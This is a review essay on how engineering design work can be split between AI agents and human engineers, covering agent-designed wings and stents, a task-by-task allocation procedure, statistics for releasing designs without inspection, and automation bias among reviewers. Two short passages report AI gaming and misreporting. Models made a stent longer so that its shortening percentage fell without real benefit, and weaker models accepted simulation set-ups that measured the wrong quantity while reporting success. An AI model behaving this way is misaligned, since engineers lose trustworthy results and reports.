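A second system, Engineering.ai (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), is organised like an engineering department. A language-model agent acts as chief engineer and assigns work to four others, which handle aerodynamics, noise, structure and optimisation. The agents pass files to one another, so each result remains available for checking.

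The researchers asked for a light, efficient wing for a small drone, with a "focus on minimizing noise". The chief engineer agent searched the literature, chose four standard wing cross-sections and planned 12 airflow simulations. The system picked the most efficient shape and simulated 432 internal structures for it, varying the skin thickness and the size and number of supports. A surrogate model trained on those results suggested a final version between the ones already tried. The whole process took two to three hours.

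Xu and colleagues report that all 432 of their structural simulations ran to completion without anyone stepping in, which is useful because previous tools often crashed or needed manual repairs. They call this a 100% success rate, but it doesn't measure whether the wings were strong enough.

The main structural result is also uncertain. The surrogate predicted a peak stress of 224 megapascals (MPa) for the final wing, about 18% lower than the 274 MPa of the best wing simulated before it. But the prediction had an uncertainty of 51 MPa, slightly more than the 50 MPa improvement.

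An aerodynamics engineer would probably have questioned two earlier steps. The 12 simulations tested the four shapes at different angles. At the highest speed, the winning shape met the air at 4 degrees and one of its rivals at 1 degree, an angle at which a symmetrical wing produces little lift. The ranking therefore partly reflects the test conditions. The noise program also gave all four shapes the same loudness at each speed. Xu and colleagues present this as a finding about physics, but it could equally be a limit of the program. Its predictions were off by 4 to 6 decibels in wind-tunnel comparisons, while the slowest and fastest flights differed by only about 3.

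Because of that tie, noise had no effect on the choice of wing, although the request had put noise first. Even without the tie, noise would have counted for less than efficiency, because the system's scoring formula gave efficiency 60% of the weight and noise 40%, nearly reversing the request's emphasis.

Xu and colleagues report no physical wing, but some companies have built what their software designed. The University of Sheffield says that software from the company LEAP 71 designed a copper rocket engine "autonomously without human intervention", and *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71* (AEL, 2024) confirms that the engine ran at AEL's test site. Two larger engines later went from specification to firing in under three weeks, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines*. But Sheffield also credits its own team's guidance for the first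 engine working on the first attempt, and people had put their experience into the software before it ran.

The start-up Quilter makes a similar claim about a computer that booted on the first attempt. VentureBeat reports that the project took 38.5 hours of human work, against the 428 that professional designers had quoted. I-Connect007's *Quilter Unveils World’s First Computer Designed by AI* (2025) makes clear that an engineer started with a finished circuit diagram, so the software arranged the parts on the board but did not decide what the computer should contain.

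### A stent, a phone stand and a cup lifter

A stent, a small mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open, is much closer to the products at issue here, because a doctor fits it inside a patient. Expanding it strains the metal at every bend. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts*, Starostina, Hermann and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to reduce that strain in a magnesium stent. The model could change about 1,650 dimensions but had only 15 simulations, each taking about two hours.

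The language model lowered the stent's strain measure by 32%, at a cost of $19 in fees. Tosca, an established industrial optimiser, lowered it by 10% from the same starting point and then stopped improving. Tosca moves a part's surface in small steps, whereas the language model also changed the stent's proportions, making the straight sections about a fifth longer and adding metal at the tips of most bends. Supporters of human direction say a company needs an experienced engineer for this sort of redesign. Starostina and colleagues caution that an expert might get more out of Tosca with different settings, and that their original stent was a published research design, not a leading commercial one.

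They also checked whether the model was using the simulation results or merely repeating general knowledge. They secretly swapped the results between bends and asked it to continue. Of the 18 bends it then predicted would be most strained, 14 were among the worst in the swapped results and only one was among the worst in the real ones. So the model does learn from simulation results, and faulty results would mislead it.

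A more realistic simulation of an earlier version of the stent included squeezing it before expansion. In that simulation, the improvement shrank from 25% to 14%, though the most damaged spot had 63% less damage. All of these checks were simulations.

The 2026 demonstrations with everyday products go as far as a printed object. Stewart, Chen and Ahmed had a group of agents design a phone stand. A person described the stand, looked at the first result and asked for a more tree-like structure, and the agents then made four revisions by themselves. In six of ten trials, at least one version matched the request, and the researchers 3D-printed a stand. In one trial, an agent tried to make the struts thinner by increasing the minimum feature size, the same setting that Ha and Carstensen's engineers adjust, but increasing it makes struts thicker. The next design scored well for other reasons, so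 the agent raised the setting twice more before it detected that the scores were falling. These agents ran on small open models, and a stronger model might not have made the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues tested stronger models on 46 kinds of mechanism, including clamps, alarm clocks and coin sorters. Together, four models solved 34 of the tasks in simulation, with one attempt each. The best model solved only 5 of the 15 hardest. Separately, the researchers printed a household device for lifting and retrieving cups, and a person operated it.

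Neither paper reports a safety test or a sale, and no other end-to-end demonstration that reports either for a consumer product has turned up. Companies may have done such work without publishing it, but there is so far no public evidence that full automation produces safe consumer products.

### Decisions that people made beforehand

People still made important choices in all these "autonomous" projects, mostly before the software started. The table lists the main choices that shaped the three most detailed cases.

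| Choice | The AI Engineer | Engineering.ai | The stent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to design | A foundation for a 20 MW turbine | A small, quiet drone wing | A stent with less strain in its bends |
| Where to start | An existing reference foundation | A standard family of wing shapes | A published stent with a fixed layout |
| What to forbid | Too much tilt, stress, resonance or fatigue | A safety factor of 1.5 or less under four kinds of load | A narrower passage, more shortening or more metal |
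| What counts as better | A score based 55% on steel and cost | 60% efficiency, 40% low noise | Lower strain in the worst bends |
| Who approved the result | CCS, for the concept only | No outside approval reported | No outside approval reported |

A small mistake in one of these choices can misdirect the whole search. A stent gets shorter as it expands, and doctors want little shortening. Starostina and colleagues found that language models sometimes made the stent longer to begin with, which reduced the percentage of shortening without any real benefit. The researchers changed the limit to a fixed distance, but someone had to notice the problem first.

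The researchers also wrote the simulation set-up themselves. When they asked six language models to write one for a simple bar, five produced a working study in most of their sessions. The weakest accepted set-ups that ran smoothly but measured something else, and reported success. A later automatic check would have received a valid number for the wrong quantity.

Supporters can reply that people need to make these choices only once. Yu and colleagues spent about three person-months setting up their system, and say it can now examine thousands of candidates at little extra cost. That setup might cost more than employing a designer if it were used for a single helmet, but a dental laboratory could spread the expense over thousands of crowns.

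Garlan and colleagues doubt that people can make all the choices at the start. They write that the idea of pressing a button and receiving the best design "doesn't work" in practice, because designers don't know what is possible, or what they would have to give up, until they have seen some designs. Their first tool calculated thousands of aircraft parts in advance, but many exceeded cost limits that nobody had entered. With their second tool, designers added constraints as they worked.

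Their tools predate the current agents, but the objection is about what people know, not what software can do. Faster software does make the problem easier to manage. If a complete run takes three hours, a company can look at the finished design, correct the requirements and start again, much as Starostina and colleagues gave their model new ways to change the stent between runs. But a person who corrects the requirements after every run is directing the design again, though less often.

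## The case for deciding task by task

When people correct the requirements between automated runs, they are already dividing the work with the software. Supporters of task-by-task allocation want companies to plan that division in advance. They argue that companies should choose between people and software for each task rather than for the whole design process, because a helmet project includes tasks as different as measuring a strap and judging how much bulk a child will put up with.

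*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) notes that researchers have long studied how to divide work between people and automation. Software developers seem to make this division task by task. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) sorted 1,535 responses from developers by the most autonomy they would accept from AI. For writing code and checking its quality, the median answer was that AI could produce the work if the developer approved it before it took effect. For design work, the median answer was that AI could only make suggestions. These are preferences, so they don't show that the developers chose the right level of autonomy for each task.

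Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, turned the idea into a procedure for safety-critical engineering.

### How Tan sorts the tasks

Tan splits a design process into tasks small enough for one acceptance rule to fit each. The company then answers these questions about every task, in order, and stops at the first that settles it:

1. Does an established program already do the job, so that AI would add nothing worthwhile? If so, the company keeps the program. Engineers already calculate stresses with tested simulation software, for example, and gain nothing by asking a language model to estimate them.
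2. Can AI contribute, and does the company permit it? If not, people work without AI. A helmet company might do this when it interviews the parents of injured children.
3. May the AI's output become the finished work? If not, a person decides and AI only advises. An engineer choosing which crashes to simulate could ask for suggestions this way.
4. Does a reliable automatic check exist? If so, the output goes forward when it passes. AI can write the geometry of a bracket, and another program can measure whether the holes are in the right places.
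5. If not, has the company tested the AI on enough similar cases to know how often the outputs it releases are wrong? If so, outputs with a high enough score go forward. Tan's example is AI summaries of routine inspection records. Engineers check a sample first, and after that they review only the summaries with low scores.
6. If the company has neither kind of test, a person accepts, revises or rejects the AI's draft. An instruction leaflet is an example.

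A check that somebody could write but hasn't written doesn't count. Until it exists, a person has to judge the output.

Tan declines to rank these arrangements because they provide different kinds of assurance. A sound automatic check shows that this bracket meets the formalised requirement, but that requirement may leave something out. A test on many cases gives an error rate for the group, but any one output could be wrong. A signature shows that an authorised person accepted the draft, but that person may have trusted the machine too readily.

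*HAIF* (2026), a scheme for teams that mix people and AI, also considers how much harm an error could do and how well the AI has done that type of task before. It restricts the use of an AI system that has no record at a task where errors could endanger safety. Tan would let an untried model design a bracket if the automatic check were sound, because the check rejects bad geometry whatever produced it. Tan's approach is reasonable if the check covers everything that matters about the bracket. If it doesn't, the AI's record is useful evidence about what the check misses, and HAIF's restriction makes more sense.

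### A wing spar in 17 tasks

Tan tried the procedure on a spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. A spar isn't a consumer product, and Tan only analysed a 2.4-metre aluminium segment on a computer. Before the run, Tan fixed the requirements, tools and acceptance rules and divided the work into 17 tasks. Six used established programs. In another six, Tan made the decision with AI advice, and in four Tan accepted or rejected an AI draft. The remaining task, writing the geometry, used an automatic check. No task relied on a test over many similar cases, because there was only one spar.

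The language model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program that draws the spar, without access to the checking software or a correct version. The shape passed all 23 of the software's checks at the first attempt. These included counting the faces and measuring the position and radius of each hole to within a thousandth of a millimetre. If the model had failed three times, an engineer would have written the program instead, and that version would have had to pass the same checks.

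Tan tested the checking software beforehand on 15 deliberately flawed versions of a correct spar, including one with a hole moved by 1 mm, and it rejected all of them. One success is little evidence of how often Claude would write a correct program, but the rule doesn't depend on that rate. The checks covered only the geometry, so Tan separately judged whether the shape suited the analysis.

Established programs then divided the spar into small elements and calculated the stresses. Engineers usually repeat such a simulation with smaller elements, because if the answer changes a lot, it isn't yet numerically reliable. Tan had decided in advance that a stress could change by no more than 5% between the medium and fine versions.

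The most important stress was in the flanges, the flat strips along the top and bottom of the spar. At the highest load, it rose from 182.6 MPa in the medium version to 246.5 MPa in the fine one, a difference of 26% of the higher figure. Even the higher stress was only 53% of the 469 MPa limit, so a program that only compared the stress with the limit would have passed the spar. Under Tan's rule, the spar couldn't pass while the result was still changing that much, so the decision went to Tan, the engineer.

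The high stress was at the corner where the simulation applied the load. Tan had expected misleading peaks at the clamped end and excluded that area, but hadn't expected any at the other end. With both ends excluded, the stress barely changed, from 179.4 to 179.7 MPa. Tan calculated this only after recording the verdict and didn't use it to award a pass. The stress in the stiffeners, the small plates that brace the spar, was also still changing. Tan recorded both results as limitations and left a better model for a later version.

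The spar did pass the buckling check. It could take 4.8 times the specified load before buckling, against a requirement of 1.5, and this result hardly changed between versions.

A similar rule might have kept Engineering.ai from settling on a drone wing whose predicted improvement was within the margin of error.

Tan's study shows that a company could follow the procedure and that it need not automatically accept a good-looking number. The study is weak evidence that the procedure improves designs. Tan invented the framework, wrote the records, made all the engineering judgements and ran the workflow only once. Nobody did the same job in the usual way for comparison. Tan therefore does not claim that the spar is safe or that the method saves time.

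### What 300 clean trials can show

Makers of custom-made goods can use the calibrated test that was not possible for Tan's spar. Suppose a dental laboratory has software that designs crowns and gives each design a confidence score. The laboratory wants to release, without inspection, every design that scores above 90. Technicians first inspect a sample of $n$ such designs and find no faults.

If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of $n$ clean results in a row would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence:

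$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So 300 clean trials support a claim that fewer than about 1% of released designs are faulty. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the exact numbers as 29 clean trials for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%. Drug-safety specialists use the same "rule of 3" for side effects that did not occur in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

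A limit of 1% may be too loose for a product that goes in someone's mouth. A laboratory that released 10,000 crowns a year could send out up to about 100 faulty ones and stay within that limit. If the technicians found a single fault among the 300 designs, the limit would rise to about 1.6%.

The trials also have to be independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) warns that treating invoices from one supplier's template as separate trials can make the result look more certain than it is. Three hundred crowns from one dentist's scanner could all share the same scanning error, or all lack an error that is common elsewhere.

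A trial that finds no faults is evidence only against faults that its inspection could have found. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers to check how thoroughly and for how long a study monitored for harm. A technician can see that a dental crown fits a model of the tooth, but not whether it will crack after three years of chewing.

Gathering enough evidence to release much of the work without expert review can take thousands of checks. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested a method on questions about company accounts. One language model answered each question, and a second scored the answer and suggested corrections, for up to ten rounds. The method released answers that scored high enough and sent the other questions to an expert. It compared several minimum scores for release, allowed for the risk that one would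 look safe by luck, and aimed to keep errors among released answers below 5%.

With 1,000 expert checks, the method released an average of only 2.5% of answers, because in 27 of 30 repetitions there was too little evidence to approve any rule. With 5,000 checks, it released 24%, and about 1.2% of those were wrong. Simply trusting the second model whenever it gave five scores in a row of at least 0.95 released 77% of answers, but 5.7% of those were wrong.

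Cho and Sun's analysis applies to crowns too, although they used a corrected answer key in place of live experts and a 5% error rate would be far too high for most safety decisions. The number of checks needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap between the true error rate and the permitted one. In their simulations, narrowing the gap from five percentage points to one raised the number from 600 to 16,300.

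A busy dental laboratory can collect that many cases, but a carmaker designing a new platform (the shared structure under several models) has only one. Even if it builds 100,000 cars on the platform, they all share one design, so they count as a single trial of the software's ability to design platforms. Tan therefore rules out calibrated release for one-off work. The carmaker could still use it for recurring jobs within the programme, such as sorting thousands of test reports.

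Calibration also has to be repeated when the AI model changes, because the 300 clean crowns are evidence about the old model. Say a laboratory designs 500 crowns a month and 60% of them score above 90. It would need one month of inspections to support a 1% limit and ten months to support 0.1%. If its supplier replaced the model every six months, it could never support the stricter limit unless it kept using an old version. Switching to a different type of crown could also make the old results irrelevant. An automatic check like the one on the spar avoids this problem because it measures each new shape directly.

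### Sending doubtful cases to a person

Calibrated release covers only the designs that go out. The rest go to people, and whether the whole arrangement beats having people do everything depends partly on how well they handle those cases. Tan gives a formula for the comparison:

$$d_{gate} - d_M \;\ge\; P(E)\,\big[\,q_M(E) - \eta - \gamma\,\big]$$

The left side is the increase in the share of designs that are good when software releases some of them. $P(E)$ is the share it releases, and $q_M(E)$ is the error rate people would have had on those designs. $\eta$ is the share of released designs that break the formalised requirement, and $\gamma$ is the share that meet it but fail the original requirement.

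Suppose software releases 70% of crowns. Of those, 1% break the formalised requirement and another 0.5% meet it but are still bad. If technicians would have got 2% of the same crowns wrong, the arrangement lowers the overall error rate by at least 0.35 percentage points. But software tends to release the easy crowns, and if technicians would have got only 1% of those wrong, the formula no longer guarantees any gain. A supplier that quotes the technicians' average error rate over all crowns therefore makes the wrong comparison.

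The formula also assumes that people do as well on the referred cases as they would have without AI. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar assumption in medicine. The researchers gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure, which can have up to three causes at once. An AI system estimated the likelihood of each cause. For one group, the researchers hid the estimates they knew to be wrong and instead displayed a message that the model "defers to you."

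On those conditions, clinicians failed to give a needed treatment 42% of the time, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. Some may have taken the missing estimate as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed that it did not mean this. Referral did bring unnecessary treatments back down to about the level without AI. Among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points, but these clinicians also differed from the others in age and training, so experience may not be the reason.

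The result may not carry over to crowns, because the clinicians could still see the AI's estimates for the patient's other conditions, whereas a technician would probably design the whole crown. Even so, a laboratory should measure how well its technicians design referred crowns rather than assume it.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) points out that a model can be confidently wrong, and a rule that refers only low-scoring designs to a technician will miss those errors. A laboratory should therefore keep inspecting a few high-scoring designs after release begins.

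### The helmet, task by task

The table applies Tan's arrangements to the child's bicycle helmet. It is an illustration, and no company is known to have tested this plan.

| Task | Regime | Reason | What happens on failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw the shell and liner | AI draws; automatic check | Software can measure thickness and coverage exactly | AI tries again up to three times, then an engineer draws them |
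| Simulate the drops | Established program, no AI | Tested software already does this | An engineer corrects the model or orders a physical test |
| Decide how much of the head to cover | Person decides with AI advice | Protection has to be weighed against bulk | The design waits until someone decides |
| List the ways children might misuse it | AI drafts; person accepts or rejects | Nobody can write a complete list to check against | A safety engineer adds what is missing |
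| Sort customer complaints by danger | Calibrated test | Many similar messages arrive, and staff can label a sample | A person reads every uncertain message |
| Try the helmet on children | People only, no AI | Staff need to see discomfort and odd behaviour for themselves | The designers change the fit and try again |

Under this plan, AI does much of the drawing and sorting, while people make the decisions about coverage and misuse. Another company could reasonably divide the work differently. For example, a company without a reliable program for measuring the liner would need an engineer to check each drawing.

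### Faults between tasks

The helmet could still be dangerous even if every task in the table succeeded. Suppose one team sets the liner's thickness and another adds thicker comfort pads. Each part passes its own check, but the new pads raise the helmet by a centimetre and leave the lower back of the head exposed. Mohammed's processor components failed in much the same way when combined.

Tan accepts this objection. Even a sound check gives a worthless answer if it receives wrong numbers from an earlier task. Splitting the work can also create gaps, because reviewers who look only at what the automatic checks leave out may each assume someone else has covered the rest.

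Small risks can also add up. If each of 17 tasks had a 1% chance of a fault, the chance of at least one fault could be as high as 17%. A second check may help less than expected. *R-BED* shows that if two checks each miss a fault 1% of the time, the chance that both miss it can be anything from zero to 1%. The often-quoted figure of 0.01% is right only if the checks' mistakes are independent.

The company can partly address this problem by recording what each task assumes about the work it receives and checking those assumptions before the task begins. In Tan's study, the program that divided the spar into elements first confirmed that the geometry had passed its 23 checks. The company can also test the finished product. Dropping a complete helmet with its pads in place would reveal some faults that separate checks missed, but only for the kinds of impact tested.

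Neither measure guarantees that the parts work together, and Tan leaves a general method to future research. Someone therefore needs to be responsible for the whole helmet and have the power to halt the project. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* warns that a critic may spot a problem without the authority to stop the work.

### Expert sorting and the cost of records

Critics can also say that the procedure only moves expert judgement to an earlier stage. Somebody has to decide where one task ends and the next begins, whether AI adds anything, and whether a formalised requirement is good enough. Tan agrees that these decisions require judgement and that engineers may sort the same work differently. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) allows several kinds of check on one task, so code might go through automatic tests, a sampled audit and a legal sign-off. Tan would instead split such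 a job into separate tasks.

The reply is that early, written judgements are easier to challenge. Tan's rule for the spar overlooked the end where the load was applied. Because Tan had fixed the rule before seeing any results, the mistake was obvious afterwards, and nobody could quietly extend the excluded area to get a pass. Experts are still needed as much as before, but they can judge the rule before they know which answer would be convenient.

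Records also take time to write. Claude wrote the spar program in about 40 seconds, but Tan also prepared 17 task records, 32 test cases for the checking software and a list of 61 files that could not change during the run. For a small change to one helmet strap, that much preparation could easily take longer than having an engineer make the change and a colleague check it.

Tan's best evidence for keeping records comes from an audit of an earlier analysis of the same spar, done in April 2026 without the new procedure. None of the 22 pieces of work audited had enough evidence on file to meet Tan's conditions. Checks that the original record described as formal or statistical were in fact a person's unrecorded judgement. The work may have been correct, but a later reader could not tell which results a program had verified and which a person had only looked over.

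The work of producing the records is easier to justify when a company can reuse them. A dental laboratory could apply one set to thousands of crowns until the software changed, and a helmet company could adapt one set for each new size. Tan doesn't report how many hours the records took, so the study doesn't establish how much reuse would justify the work.

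## Do people choose well among AI designs and catch their faults?

In the helmet plan, a person still decides how much of the head to cover, which means choosing the best of several designs that may all be acceptable. The person also judges whether the list of possible misuses is complete, which means noticing what is wrong with a particular design, including problems that nobody asked about. These jobs take different skills, so a designer could be good at one and poor at the other.

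### Choosing among AI-generated drones

*Ceci N'est Pas un Drone* (Xu, Martelaro and McComb, 2025), from Carnegie Mellon University, reports the most direct experiment on how people choose among designs. The researchers gave three design problems to 156 students, of whom 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking an engineering design course. In one problem, a fire department needed a drone to watch wildfires that could hover for a long time, carry at least 10 kg, climb fast and stay steady in a crosswind.

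Participants picked the drone they thought best from sets of 2, 8 and 16 that generative software had designed. They judged each set from 3D pictures, from performance figures in a table and chart, and from both together. The accompanying table gives the share of all participants who picked the drone that the researchers had calculated to be best.

| Drones in the set | Random guessing | Pictures only | Numbers only | Both |
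|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 10.6% | 96.9% | 63.8% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.3% | 47.5% | 30.0% |
| 16 | 6.3% | 0.6% | 41.3% | 24.4% |

(The percentages fit 160 responses, four more than the stated number of participants, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.)

People did best with numbers alone, and adding pictures made them less accurate. With pictures alone they did much worse than random guessing, so the pictures must have steered them away from the three top-scoring drones. All three looked odd, with propellers above or below the level of the body, and one was also lopsided. Participants preferred symmetrical drones with everything on one level.

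The set of two drones shows how strong this preference was. The odd-looking drone could hover twice as long as the conventional one and lift nearly twice as much, and it cost $187 less. Of the 155 participants who chose it when they saw only the numbers, 55 switched to the conventional drone when they also saw the pictures. One student wrote of the best performer in another set, "I don't think it would actually work in real life." Another went by the figures and wrote, "even though A looks strange, it outperforms B in every metric."

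Accuracy also fell as the sets grew, which the researchers take as a sign of choice overload, where people choose worse because they have too many options. Their evidence for this is weaker because, as they acknowledge, they didn't vary the number of options separately from the problem. Each set belonged to a different problem, and the set of two was easy because one drone was better on nearly every figure. A random guess is also less likely to be right when there are more options. When participants saw only numbers, they did nearly four times as well as chance on 8 drones and between six and seven times as well on 16.

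### What counted as the best drone

The researchers ranked the drones with a standard method called TOPSIS. It imagines an ideal drone with the best value in the set on every measure, and a worst drone with the worst value on every measure. Each real drone $i$ then gets a score:

$$C_i = \frac{d_i^-}{d_i^+ + d_i^-}$$

Here $d_i^+$ is the drone's distance from the ideal and $d_i^-$ its distance from the worst, so a score near 1 is good. The distances weighted four measures equally: hover time, maximum lift, effective lift and cost. Effective lift is maximum lift minus the drone's own weight, so the score in effect counted lift twice.

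Steadiness in a crosswind didn't count towards the score, although the wildfire problem required it for safety. The researchers had told participants that the designs might not work in real life and that they should consider factors the simulation left out. A student who rejected a lopsided drone because it might be unstable in wind would have been following those instructions but would have been marked wrong. Xu, Martelaro and McComb accept that people may have seen something useful in the pictures that the simulation didn't capture.

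Some of the performance figures also look doubtful. The top-scoring drone in the set of 16 weighs 10.8 kg and can supposedly lift 241 kg, but the paper lists its maximum thrust as about 1,001 newtons, enough to hold up only about 102 kg. Unless the two figures describe different conditions, at least one of them is wrong. An engineer who noticed this would have had good reason not to choose a design based on the figures.

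So the experiment is good evidence that pictures change people's choices and that people favour familiar shapes, but it can't show whether those choices were worse for the fire department. Flying the two drones from the smallest set in a crosswind would have helped settle whether the 55 people who switched were prejudiced or right. A set in which the best drone looked conventional would also have helped, because a preference for familiar shapes would then have raised the scores.

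Failure was easier to judge in a study of mounting brackets. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) describes earlier work in which mechanical designers used the generative design feature of Autodesk's Fusion 360 for the first time. They set up the problem and judged the many solutions the software produced. Most of the brackets they submitted were unusable. Some were too heavy, too weak or too big, and others left too little room around the bolt holes for mounting. These designers knew the task and ordinary design software, so their trouble was with directing the new tool and judging its results. More practice might have helped.

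### Approving whatever the software suggests

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) separates the errors it causes into two types. People make an error of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by approving a liner because the software rated it highly. They make an error of omission when they miss a problem the software didn't flag, such as a strap that can catch on a climbing frame. Automatic checks tend to find only the faults somebody thought to check for, so a design reviewer's job is largely to prevent errors of omission.

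Approval can become routine even for people who know the subject. In *Transformer-Based Interfaces for Mechanical Assembly Design* (2025), people designed gear trains while an AI model suggested the next part. A participant who knew little about gears said, "I am going to trust the AI." An experienced gear designer also kept choosing the top suggestion. When the model rated every option equally, he became frustrated and indecisive instead of falling back on his own intuition. This is an anecdote about one designer, but a company would hire him for his experience.

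Software engineering students described something similar in focus groups for *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026). One said the AI went ahead and finished a design, so the student never saw what was wrong with it. Another, stuck and short of time, checked one AI model's answer by asking other models, which "kept giving similar answers". A company that uses a second model to review the first could have the same problem.

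The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work, or if they already viewed AI favourably. Design software often requires such extra work, because users can approve a dental crown with one click but must redesign it if they reject it.

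People may also check software less carefully when it is usually right. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people made diagrams with an AI tool rigged to fail 10%, 30% or 50% of the time. People who saw more errors used the tool less. The experiment measured use, not how carefully people checked, and even its lowest error rate is far above what a reviewer would see after good automatic checks. Still, it suggests that people will trust reliable software more, including on the rare occasions when it is wrong.

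### How often reviewers are misled

The best figures come from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a sample was above or below 25%. They gave their own estimate first, then saw the AI's. In 560 assessments with AI support, they changed their answer to match the AI's 67 times. Of these changes, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, leaving the experts with nine fewer correct answers than they started with.

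The paper reports that experts gave in to wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 assessments, an automation bias rate of about 7%. The 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so the rate among those with wrong advice must have been higher. Time pressure didn't make the experts give in more often, but it made their estimates less accurate when they did.

Some researchers think that laboratory studies exaggerate automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine hired online workers for tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. All four studies that didn't find the bias used experts on tasks from their own field. Three studies that used experts on suitable tasks did find it, but the effect was much weaker. A helmet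 engineer who is accountable for injuries to children probably checks more carefully than an online worker paid a few cents a case.

There is less research on engineers. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of people reviewing computer code that contained planted faults. Some sections were labelled as the work of a fictional AI tool, although people had written all the original code. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled code but didn't examine it more closely. The experiment isolates the effect of the label, so it doesn't measure how many of an AI's own mistakes reviewers would catch.

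No study was found that measures how many faults product-safety reviewers catch in AI-generated designs. The closest study, *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, 2025), instead tested AI in the reviewer's role, asking language models to list the ways six consumer products could fail and to suggest remedies. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports that Collier et al. found the models adequate at thinking up hazards but poor at numerical risk assessment.

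Siddique, a safety researcher, offers a theory of what happens when an engineer reviews an AI's list of hazards. After reading the list, the engineer has more trouble thinking of other kinds of hazard. Checking the entries takes most of the time because it has a clear end, while looking for missing hazards is open-ended. Siddique estimates, without measurements, that checking takes 60 to 70% of the effort. The engineer may also doubt a hazard because the AI left it out, and managers who see a draft appear in minutes may allow less time for the whole job. The theory fits the experiments on automation bias, but nobody has tested it on a safety team.

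### The faults that get past the automatic checks

A reviewer's value depends on which faults are left to find. Suppose software produces 1,000 crowns and 50 of them are faulty. Automatic checks catch 90% of the faulty ones, which leaves 5 among 955 crowns. The number that reach patients is then

$$N f\,(1-c)(1-r)$$

where $N$ is the number of designs, $f$ the share that are faulty, $c$ the share of faults that the automatic checks catch, and $r$ the share of the *remaining* faults that the reviewer catches. If $r$ is 60%, 2 faulty crowns reach patients. If $r$ is 10%, because only subtle faults remain, the average is 4.5.

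An ordinary test of the reviewer could easily hide this difference. Suppose the reviewer catches about two-thirds of the 45 faults that the automatic checks also catch, and one in ten of the other 5. In a test on all 50, the reviewer would catch about 60%. The company might conclude that review removes 60% of the danger, when it removes only 10% of the danger left after the automatic checks. A company should therefore test reviewers on faults that its automatic checks miss.

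Review also takes time. At five minutes each, checking 955 crowns takes about 80 hours, which is about 27 hours per fault caught if the reviewer catches 60% of the faults in them and about 160 hours if the reviewer catches 10%. Better software might be cheaper. Raising the automatic catch rate from 90% to 96% would catch as many more faults as the 60% reviewer, and raising it to 91% would match the 10% reviewer. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the sound crowns, 19 also go back for needless work. A reviewer who edits designs can introduce new faults too.

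Another problem is that only one crown in 191 is faulty, so a reviewer working at this pace could go about two full working days between faults, with no evidence that the checking is worthwhile. If Anthis and colleagues' result applies here, people will trust the software most during these stretches.

A mass-produced helmet has a single design, and the same error rates would give it about a 0.5% chance of containing a fault that had passed the checks. A team can spend weeks on that design and may find subtle faults that nobody would find in five minutes. The evidence on routine approval is therefore more worrying for custom-made goods, where each design gets little attention.

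### When people and AI do better together

Even a fallible reviewer might be worth keeping if people and AI together did better than either alone. For years the main evidence on this was a review, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, most of which predate today's generative tools. It measures effects in Hedges' $g$, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

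People with AI did better than people alone ($g = 0.64$) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone ($g = -0.23$). In an average experiment, then, the best policy would have been to let the stronger one work alone. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the disadvantage of combining them was no longer clear when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023.

When people had to decide between fixed options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone ($g = -0.27$). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the combination did better ($g = 0.19$), although with only 34 results that gain could be chance. Human-directed design includes both kinds of task. A GM designer who reshapes a roofline with an airflow model is creating something, while a designer who picks from a gallery or approves a finished part is making a decision. Going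 by these results, adding a person to the AI is most likely to disappoint when the person's job is to pick or approve.

Whether the person or the AI was better at the task to begin with mattered even more. One set of experiments used the same kind of AI help for different tasks. The AI alone scored 73% at spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone 55% and the two together 69%. The AI scored 73% at identifying birds, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to ignore the AI. If so, human review should help most with questions that experienced designers answer better than software, which may include how children will misuse a helmet.

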